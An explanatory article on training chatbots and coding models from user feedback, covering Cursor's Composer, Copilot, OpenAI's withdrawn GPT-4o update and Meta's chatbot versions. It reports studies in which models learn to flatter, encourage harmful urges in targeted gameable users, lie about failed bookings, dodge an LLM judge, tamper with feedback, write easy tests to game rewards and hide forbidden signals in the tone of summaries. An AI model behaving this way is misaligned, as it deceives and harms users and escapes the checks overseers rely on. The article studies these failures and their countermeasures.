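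A fast loop also limits which feedback the reward can include. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour, so a five-hour loop trains it on users' first reactions. To learn from how users judge longer tasks once they are finished, Cursor would have to slow the loop or train Composer on reactions to its older versions.

Cursor also hopes to tailor Composer to particular organisations. A single organisation supplies far less data than all of Cursor's users, so a specialised loop would have to be slower or noisier.

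Small changes are hard to detect. Reliably detecting a fall in dissatisfied follow-ups from 10% to 9.7% takes roughly 150,000 users in each group of an A/B test. If a single five-hour update causes only a tenth of that change, the test needs a hundred times as many users. In practice, Cursor can measure the combined effect of many updates but can learn little about the effect of any one of them.

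Frequent updates allow a fault to build up without any version failing a test. In the earlier flattery example, one round of training raised the share of flattering answers from 10% to 11.8%. If that round took a month, a rule that blocks any rise of more than one percentage point would stop the release. A five-hour loop makes 144 updates in a month. If each contributed equally to the same rise, the share would grow by about 0.01 points per update, and every version would pass. The company can prevent this by comparing each version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor.

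The total drift depends on how far the weights move and on what users reward, so the number of rounds alone is not enough to compare the two loops. Twenty rounds raised flattery to 85% in that example, and Composer completes twenty cycles in about four days, but a live update normally moves the weights much less than a month's retraining does.

Fast updates also prevent some faults caused by out-of-date reward scores. Suppose users enjoy compliments at first and then tire of them. A reward model trained on last month's choices would keep favouring compliments, while continuous updates would start to discourage them within hours. Fast updates don't help if users keep rewarding the wrong thing.

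Continuous updating also makes repairs quicker. Meta needed three versions, which means several months at its pace, to undo the sharp rise in emoji use. Cursor could change its reward and release a corrected Composer on the same day, provided it had noticed the problem. Having time to review an update also doesn't guarantee a good decision. OpenAI put its April 2025 update to GPT-4o through automated evaluations, staff testing and an A/B test, and still had to withdraw it.

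### Cursor and Copilot since March 2026

Cursor published its account of Composer's live loop in March 2026. Its later descriptions of Composer's training concentrate on simulated work. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. To keep the samples fresh, Cursor sends new weights to the agents while they work, so the end of a long task comes from a more recent version of the model than the beginning. Cursor also watches for odd habits in the model, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and adds rewards to correct them.

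For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. It also gave the model written hints at the point where it went wrong. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools and trained the model towards the probabilities it produced with that list in its context. This resembles the method described earlier that learns from a user's follow-up message, except that Cursor supplies the hint.

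*Introducing Composer 2.5* doesn't mention live updates, but Cursor could still be applying them to a model trained this way.

Users' choices still shape the training, but more slowly. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes two loops. In the outer loop, Cursor collects thumbs ratings, comments and A/B results, classifies the weaknesses they reveal, and uses these to design evaluations and harder training tasks. In the inner loop, the model trains on those tasks. A thumbs-down can therefore lead Cursor to write many new tasks without serving as a reward itself, which gives staff a chance to judge whether the user was right.

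Cursor also trains on its users' sessions in bulk. It says the training data for Grok 4.5, which it developed with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens of interactions between developers and agents.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes the single model behind Copilot's newest inline suggestions, which replaces three separate models. During reinforcement learning, another language model judges each output with a yes-or-no verdict, which serves as the reward. A/B tests then measure what developers do with the suggestions, so their reactions are used mainly to compare versions. Using the judge's verdict as the reward avoids training the model directly to get its suggestions accepted, although the judge may have its own biases.

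In the last of those tests, the new model and a revised editor client reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 10.1%, but the result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The teams got a larger reduction, 22.4%, without changing the model, by stopping the editor from showing suggestions again after the developer had ignored them.

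## Models that learn to influence the person who chooses

A model that helps a tenant write to a landlord can earn a better rating by writing a better letter or by changing how the tenant judges letters. If the model tells the tenant that a letter about repairs never needs to mention the law, the tenant may approve a letter that leaves the law out, even though the letter is no better.

Let R(y, u) be the reward for an answer y, where u is the user's beliefs, mood and preferences when they judge it. The model can raise the reward by writing a better letter, which changes y, or by influencing the user, which changes u. Training uses only the resulting number, so it can strengthen either behavior. The compliment in answer B already raises the reward partly through u if it puts the tenant in a good mood just before they click. Stronger influence lasts longer and changes how the user judges later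 answers.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when its users reward bad answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four types:

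| Situation | What earns good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user feels a harmful urge, such as theft or drug use | Encouragement | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help: the user wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
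| Action advice: the user wonders whether to try something risky, such as gambling | The user goes ahead, enjoys it and rates later answers higher | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions: the user asks for the model's view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another copy of Llama played most of the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. GPT-4o-mini did this for action advice, where Llama wasn't realistic enough. Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot in batches. In each round, they treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot directly on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which can learn from single outputs labelled good or bad, without preference pairs. The updated chatbot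 talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings levelled off.

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, except some in action advice. Its safety training often discouraged the answers that scored highest, and KTO could reinforce only answers that the model itself produced. Even so, Williams and colleagues saw harmful behaviour within a few rounds, and it grew more extreme as training continued. They got similar results with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Some of the behaviour also spread to new situations. The model trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings, which had not been part of its training.

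Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user. Their therapy chatbot mostly exploited the user's existing wish for approval. Action advice comes closer to changing the user, because the model's first answer affects what the user does, which affects how the user rates the rest of the conversation.

### Singling out 2% of users

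Few people who ask for help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with "gameable" users, who rewarded such encouragement, and other users, who rewarded sound advice. The model could distinguish the two groups by notes on their character, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

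Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. In a pair of nearly identical conversations, changing only the notes on the user's character changed the model's answer.

Having few gameable users does little to stop a model from learning to target them. Suppose encouragement gets a reward of 1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, and sound advice gets the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, the reward averages −0.96 for encouraging everyone, 0.96 for giving everyone sound advice, and 1 for encouraging only the gameable users. Targeting them raises the overall average by only 0.04 over giving everyone sound advice, but it raises the reward in their conversations from −1 to 1. Training can therefore teach the model to respond differently to whatever distinguishes those conversations.

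To do this, the model needs good evidence that a user is gameable. If p is the probability that the user is gameable, encouragement earns 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%. If p starts at 2%, a single cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise it above 50%. A note calling the user gullible could be such a cue. Weaker cues can also add up, and two independent ones that are each eight times as common among gameable users would be enough. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has more chances to collect them.

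Williams and colleagues tested other cues with a population that was half gameable. The model learned to target users whose notes mentioned a liking for red, an arbitrary trait that the researchers had given only to gameable users. When there were no notes and the opening messages revealed little about which users were gameable, the model had difficulty telling them apart in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When both groups opened with identical messages, it was harmful in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. These tests show that the cue need not be related to gullibility, but they don't show that training would find a weak cue shared by only 2% of users.

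Annotators are harder to target than users because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When a user chooses between outputs, the model has information about that person from their messages and any stored memory about them.

### Safety data and model judges

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of human preferences, including one from Anthropic's work with crowdworkers. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer while remaining about as harmful to the users it had learned to exploit. Without the safety data, the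 harmful training had barely changed these scores, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

They then had GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations before training. It tried four procedures:

- It answered yes or no to a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful.
- It applied a written set of principles.
- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
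- It gave a yes-or-no verdict, and the researchers used the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them.

Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and combining their advantages didn't always help. Screening backfired in booking help. The judge caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, and the model stopped making them but learned to divert users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The user never found out that the tool had failed. The judge missed much of this even though it had access to the tool's error messages and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

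Filtering failed in a different way on therapy talk and political questions. The judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful answers from the borderline ones that the judge had rated harmless. Borderline examples can move a model toward harmful answers, and the next round's borderline examples then start from that changed behavior.

Cursor's Composer escaped a penalty when it made broken tool calls, because Cursor discarded those calls. Similarly, a model can escape a penalty for any manipulation that a model judge can't detect. Using rejected conversations as negative examples penalises the manipulation that the judge detects, but leaves subtler manipulation as rewarding as before.

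### What simulated users can show

These experiments show that a common kind of training can turn a well-behaved model into one that exploits its users, if enough of the feedback rewards doing so. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens in products, because Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. Their booking tool always failed, and they acknowledge that it was unrealistic for users to take up a harmful habit and then rate the chatbot more highly.

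The simulated users were also language models, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people. A real tenant may grow suspicious after repeated compliments, or ask a friend, but real users can also have weaknesses that nobody thought to write into a prompt. The 2% result makes it less important that most people may be harder to persuade, because only a small group has to give bad feedback. Those people still have to give it consistently, and the model needs some way to identify them.

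Williams and colleagues did not test real users, citing the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to these models. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), which used human judges and found that RLHF can teach a model to mislead its evaluators about factual questions and code. Those evaluators were external annotators and the stakes were lower, so the study is stronger evidence that models can learn to mislead the people who judge them than that they learn to target vulnerable people.

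They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This is a reason to investigate those platforms, but it doesn't show that optimising for feedback caused the harm. Companion apps may attract more vulnerable people, and a model can encourage harm without having learned to do so from its users.

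Published results from larger products mainly describe average behaviour. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update and Meta's heart experiment both suggest that training on real users' reactions can change a chatbot's tone. Averages can't show whether a model treated a small group differently, so these cases neither confirm nor rule out the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

### How an outer loop can expose an incentive

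Before chatbots were widely used, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* described how a learning system can improve its results by changing its own inputs. A news recommender can predict clicks better by modeling its readers more accurately, or by changing who reads the site and what they like. The paper calls this change in inputs auto-induced distributional shift. It isn't always bad, because a collision warning that works also changes the data when it prevents crashes.

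The paper distinguishes between whether an incentive exists and whether a system can learn it. The recommender has an incentive to change its readers because doing so would improve its score. This incentive remains hidden if the training method never connects today's recommendation with tomorrow's readers. Changing the training method can reveal it, even if the recommender is scored the same way.

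One experiment uses a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. The researchers rewarded the agent only for the current round, so it should have defected, and with a simple policy gradient method it almost always did. Cooperation here stands for giving up reward now to gain influence that raises reward later.

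They then added population-based training, an outer loop that copies the best-performing models over the worst. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. By the time the outer loop compared them, the agents that had cooperated earlier were already benefiting.

A company's release tests can also favor influence that builds up over time. A model version that gradually made its users want more of what it offered could win a week-long A/B test like Meta's, even if training had scored each reply separately.

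An outer loop isn't always necessary. The researchers also trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. In three of five runs, the agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, although they were meant to maximize only the current round's reward. An agent usually repeats its last move, so one that cooperated had often cooperated in the previous round too. The reward for that earlier cooperation arrived in the current round, and the agent credited it to the current move. Training on chat logs could cause a similar mistake. A chatbot that flatters a user today probably flattered them yesterday, and training may credit today's flattery with the goodwill that yesterday's produced.

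The paper proposes "context swapping", which keeps moving the learners between parallel copies of the environment so that the later benefits of one learner's actions go to another. In the simple games, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the usual level, though it remained as high as 20% with small populations and very frequent comparisons. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to keep moving users between model versions.

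It worked poorly in a simulated news service where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, recommenders learned to predict clicks sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some influence, so the experiment shows only that population-based training increased it. The increase appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that a system has to be fairly capable to benefit from such an incentive.

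### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to measure this influence before a recommender's release. They describe a user's preferences and an item's features as two lists of numbers, u and x. The user's engagement with the item is u·x, the sum of the products of matching numbers. A recommender can raise engagement by finding a better item (x) or by changing the user's preferences (u). Some preferences are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for them, or because a strong taste produces more engagement than a mild one.

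In one simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that optimized only for the next choice had the same effect, but a weaker one. The short horizon removed the incentive to change users' preferences for later gain, but their preferences still shifted.

To predict such shifts, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past recommendations and choices. The model estimates a user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice, so it can simulate how the user would respond to a recommender before anyone releases it. This method requires an assumption about how people turn preferences into choices, and past data from a wide enough range of recommenders.

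They also needed a way to judge whether a shift was a bad one. As a baseline, they used how preferences would develop if the user saw random items. They then took the items that the user chose under the real recommender and compared two sums:

distance = total of (engagement under actual preferences − engagement under baseline preferences)

If a user's enjoyment of an item is 0.9 but would have been 0.5 without the recommender's influence, the item adds 0.4 to the measured shift. By this kind of measure, the long-term recommender was 35% worse than the short-sighted one, and the short-sighted one was 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for such shifts. The users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

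The penalty also discourages some good influence. When a chatbot explains tenancy law to a tenant, it changes which letters the tenant will approve and leaves the tenant better off. The measure would count this change as a departure from the baseline unless the company had listed it as safe. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* favours removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences, but not rewarding it for preserving them, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

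### Rewarding only the current turn

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an answer credit for the rewards that follow it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current turn, r₂ the reward for the next one, and γ a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the company sets γ to 0, only r₁ remains. Suppose the chatbot can reply in three ways when the tenant first mentions the boiler, with invented rewards:

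| First reply | Reward now | Reward for the next letter | Total with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the tenant has reported the fault in writing | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Praises the tenant's patience | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Says, wrongly, that the letter needn't mention the law | 0.5 | 0.9 | **1.4** |

With γ = 1, training favours the false advice because it makes the tenant easier to satisfy later. With γ = 0, later approval doesn't count, so the compliment has the highest reward, 0.7. A single-turn reward therefore still favours flattery that gets immediate approval. It also removes the later credit for the clarifying question, which is the most useful reply but has the lowest initial reward.

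The experiments with simulated users support this. Therapy-talk conversations lasted a single turn, including in the test with 2% gameable users, so the model had no later rating to work towards, yet it still learned to encourage harmful behaviour. A single-turn reward should have helped more in action advice, where part of the credit for the first answer came from ratings given after the user had acted on it, but Williams and colleagues did not test this. When they tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no more harm than with one or two turns, which may reflect their training method more than the incentive.

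A reward that appears to cover one turn can also include a message's later effects. Meta treats a user continuing the conversation as a sign that the last message was good, but a message can also keep the user there by making them curious, worried or reluctant to leave. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 wouldn't remove this influence, because the message has already affected the user by the time Meta records the signal.

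### Rating an action the model did not take

Some actions affect the feedback itself. For example, an agent might be able to change a setting in the feedback form that adds 7 points to every rating. The supervisor would give useful work 6 points and changing the setting 1 point. If the agent changes the setting and the supervisor then rates that action, the action earns 1 + 7 = 8 points, more than the 6 for useful work.

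In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose drawing two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and training uses only the rated one. If the agent changes the setting half the time, either action's rating rises by 3.5 points on average. Useful work then earns 9.5 and changing the setting earns 4.5, so the original gap of 5 remains.

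The general argument uses the policy gradient from the previous section. If k is the rated action and c is whatever the other action adds to the rating, the average update is

average of [(R(x, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | x)] = average of [R(x, k) × ∇ log π(k | x)]

The term with c disappears because c doesn't depend on k and ∇ log π(k | x) averages to zero over the policy's own choices. When the agent carries out the action that the supervisor rates, c depends on k and the term remains.

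Uesato and colleagues tested this in a 3D game where an agent collects apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the agent's current action | 18% | 13.4 |
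| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on approval of its current action tampered when it came across the blocks but didn't seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed. The judge of the booking chatbot failed in much the same way.

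The approval in this game came from a network trained on the true scores, so it was based on much better information than most users have. A person would have to predict the effects of an action that never happened, which is harder than judging one that did. The agents also needed around 100 million steps of training.

Decoupling also works poorly against flattery. The mathematics requires c to raise every rating equally, but a compliment affects whoever reads it, and the tenant has to read a letter to rate it, even if the chatbot didn't send it. Someone else could rate the letter, but the company would then be using an annotator's judgment instead of the user's choice.

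### Replacing later rewards with foresight

A single-turn reward undervalues the question about whether the tenant has reported the fault, because its benefit comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon but add an overseer's estimate of how much the current action will help with the rest of the task. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The policy maximises

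immediate reward + the overseer's approval

and gets no credit for the rewards that actually follow. Suppose the overseer gives the clarifying question 0.5, the compliment 0 and the false advice 0.1. The totals are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so the question wins. Even if the false advice fooled the overseer into giving it 0.3, its total would be 0.8. The overseer doesn't have to notice the manipulation, because the higher rating it later brings never reaches the first reply.

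The compliment could still be rewarded if the overseer liked it too. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy in single responses. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current approval. A therapy chatbot that gets its approval from a gameable user could therefore learn the same behaviour as before.

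Farquhar and colleagues studied tasks in which an early step can corrupt a later judgment. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that each test was correct but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were easy to pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Both models received the same feedback, but the one trained with MONA earned a lower reward and wrote better code.

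In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described one applicant's finances favourably when the application said "Welsh", but called for caution when that word alone was changed to "English". The MONA model made decisions that didn't depend on nationality and scored about as well as is possible without using it.

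When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results, they passed each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and rewarded summaries that led to the right decision. The model again learned to hide a signal of nationality in the tone of its summaries, which influenced the copy. MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging whether a step looks sensible without seeing how it turned out.

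This restriction would seriously limit a data flywheel. Whether a user returned and whether Composer's edit is still in the code an hour later are observed outcomes. A company following MONA could use them to evaluate a model but couldn't include them in the approval for earlier steps. It would also lose good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues compare these with AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert Go players first thought was a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think reward hacking does limited harm, and they advise better monitoring first.

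Reducing flattery and reducing long-term influence also call for opposite changes to when ratings are collected. A tenant who rates the letter after hearing from the landlord is less likely to reward an empty compliment. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this to reduce sycophancy, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they judge an answer. But waiting for an outcome also rewards the model for any influence it had on the tenant in the meantime. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to collect ratings in advance and reduce flattery in other ways, such as giving the evaluator more help to spot it. Delayed ratings may be better in a product where most conversations are short, because the model has little chance to influence the user. They are riskier for a companion that talks to the same person every evening, because it has weeks to shape what the user approves of before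 they rate it.

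## Checking the result with held-out users, signals and models

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to get more thumbs-ups and then tests the new version by counting thumbs-ups. When the old version writes letters to landlords, 60% of tenants give the letters a thumbs-up. The new version adds a compliment, which raises that share by five percentage points, and leaves out the repair deadline, which lowers it by only two because few tenants notice. The new version wins the test with 63%, although a housing adviser who compared the letters would choose the old ones.

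The check fails because it uses the same signal that the company trained the model to raise, so anything that raises the signal looks like an improvement. It can still catch some mistakes, since an A/B test with real users will reveal a reward model that predicts thumbs-ups badly. In Meta's heart experiment, such a test confirmed that people left more hearts, but the number of hearts couldn't show whether the extra goodbyes helped anyone.

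To check the result, a company needs a holdout, which means users, signals, prompts or model versions that it has kept out of training. Even a held-out signal can miss a problem if it favors the same flaw as the training signal. For example, if a company trains on thumbs-ups and checks with side-by-side picks, complimenting the user can improve a model's results on both.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

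OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets before every conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

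The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial individually, but each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

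Changes can pass separate tests and fail together. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a plain letter 1 point above a flattering one. Adding a thumbs signal that scores the flattering letter 1.5 points higher, with a weight of 0.5, cuts the plain letter's overall lead to 0.25. Training on fresher data alone cuts its lead on the primary reward to 0.6. With both changes, the flattering letter leads by 0.15.

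| Changes in the update | Plain letter's lead in total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Thumbs signal only | 1.00 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Fresher data only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15 |

Only the combination rewards flattery. OpenAI could measure how much the thumbs ratings contributed by training the same update without them, but it describes no such experiment, so their effect is uncertain. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from earlier the same week, gives a simpler explanation, which is that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

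The release process gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But the ratings, side-by-side picks and usage figures in that test all depend heavily on what people enjoy at the time, and OpenAI had just started using the ratings as a reward in training. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No evaluation before release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, the Model Spec, discourage it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process.

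According to OpenAI, some expert testers on its staff who had talked with the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a harsher account from The New York Times. A version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to prioritise engagement.

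The two accounts conflict on whether anyone at OpenAI identified the problem, which affects what the remedy should be. If staff gave only a vague warning, the company mainly needed a specific test for sycophancy. If they named the fault and management overruled them, management might have overruled another test too, so the testers needed the power to stop a release. In both accounts, people who had read the answers had doubts, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' numbers.

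Some critics thought that OpenAI should change the training too. Ryan Lowe, a former employee, was glad that the company had explained what happened, but considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubted that we understand all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that rewards should never come from users, because a model that games a maths test produces bad answers to maths problems, whereas one that games user metrics will try to manipulate people.

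Shear's rule would remove the direct reward for pleasing users, but OpenAI could follow it and still release a flattering model. Flattery can arise from other parts of training, and an A/B test that measures users' approval will tend to select the more flattering version.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and publish each update's known limitations. These changes address both accounts of what happened, because they add a specific test and allow staff's judgment to stop a release.

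In its first post, OpenAI also said it planned to revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could be a better training signal than a thumbs-up. But if OpenAI trained on long-term satisfaction, it could no longer use it as a separate check on the result, and would need another measure to find where it goes wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company scored how sycophantic the model's answers were in conversations resembling real traffic and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons at length 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in the main GPT-5 model's answers than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less common for paying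 users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the evaluation used a grader independent of the one that supplied the reward. If both graders miss the same kind of flattery, GPT-5 could have learned to produce it and still scored well. Testing on real traffic doesn't solve this, because it changes the prompts but not the grader.

A test by another company avoids the problem of a shared grader. Anthropic assessed the early summer 2025 versions of several OpenAI models, partly by having an AI agent hold thousands of simulated conversations with them. It was somewhat concerned about harm from misuse and sycophancy with every model except o3. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so its result calls for caution, but it suggests that sycophancy wasn't confined to the update OpenAI had withdrawn.

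OpenAI later added evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The addendum covers an October 2025 update that the company worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that responses falling short of its desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common.

### Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot

Meta had a similar disappointment and published more of the numbers. Before Meta releases a new version of its social chatbot, the new and previous versions answer the same prompts, and a preference model picks the better answer in each pair. The new version's win rate is the share of pairs it wins. Nie and colleagues report separate win rates for user traffic and internal traffic, which comes from contractors, researchers and content specialists who chat with the model on a test interface.

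| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Engagement breadth in A/B test | Engagement depth in A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, but on internal traffic it lost to its predecessor more often than it won. With real users, depth fell by 2.9%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so the true loss could be close to zero, but the result is still much worse than the previous version's 18.2% gain.

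Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now treat a very high win rate, or a wide gap between the two win rates, as a warning. They adopted a ceiling of 65%, with 60% as the ideal.

The gap looks like a better warning than the ceiling, because it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version in the table. The ceiling would also have flagged versions 11 and 14, which were among Meta's most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the ceiling, but version 14's win rate on user traffic was 68.1%, which is above it. Any threshold can only be a rough guide, because there is only one failure to base it on.

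It is also unclear what the gap measures. In their text, Nie and colleagues describe the two win rates as results on different prompts, but a chart caption attributes them to reward models trained on different traffic. The warning therefore came from either a different kind of prompt or a different judge.

Other checks missed the failure. Meta's second preference model, which reads both answers together, gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8% on user traffic. It had learned from the same annotators as the first model and made the same mistake. Scores from the models that predict thumbs-ups and continued conversations also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

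Meta's final test measured engagement, which was also what Meta set out to raise. Meta counted version 12 as a failure because people used it less. If it had kept lonely users chatting longer by flattering them, depth would have risen and Meta's main measures would have shown a success. The A/B test was independent of the reward model's mistakes, but it couldn't show whether more engagement was good for users. Meta also tracks other qualities, such as false refusals and preachy answers, but its main measures of success in these tests are breadth and depth.

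### Keeping some users on an old version

More use can be a sign that a product has got worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results deteriorate. The number of queries rises at first because people have to search more, but eventually more people abandon the search engine.

Keeping some users on the old version for months can help, but this kind of long A/B test wasn't enough on its own when Google's search advertising team studied ads blindness, people's tendency to ignore ads after seeing too many bad ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that showing more ads immediately affects clicks and also gradually changes people's willingness to click. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it varies with the season and with other updates, so the team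 found it practically impossible to separate the two effects by statistical adjustment.

Google solved this by adding a "post-period". After showing the two groups different ads for months, it gave both the same treatment. Any remaining difference must come from the earlier ads' effect on people.

The same design could detect a chatbot's influence on its users. In the previous section's notation, a user's reward R(y, u) depends on the answer y and on the user's own state u. During the long test, both differ between the groups. In the post-period, everyone gets answers from the same version, so the difference in ratings is

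average R(y, u after the new version) − average R(y, u after the old version)

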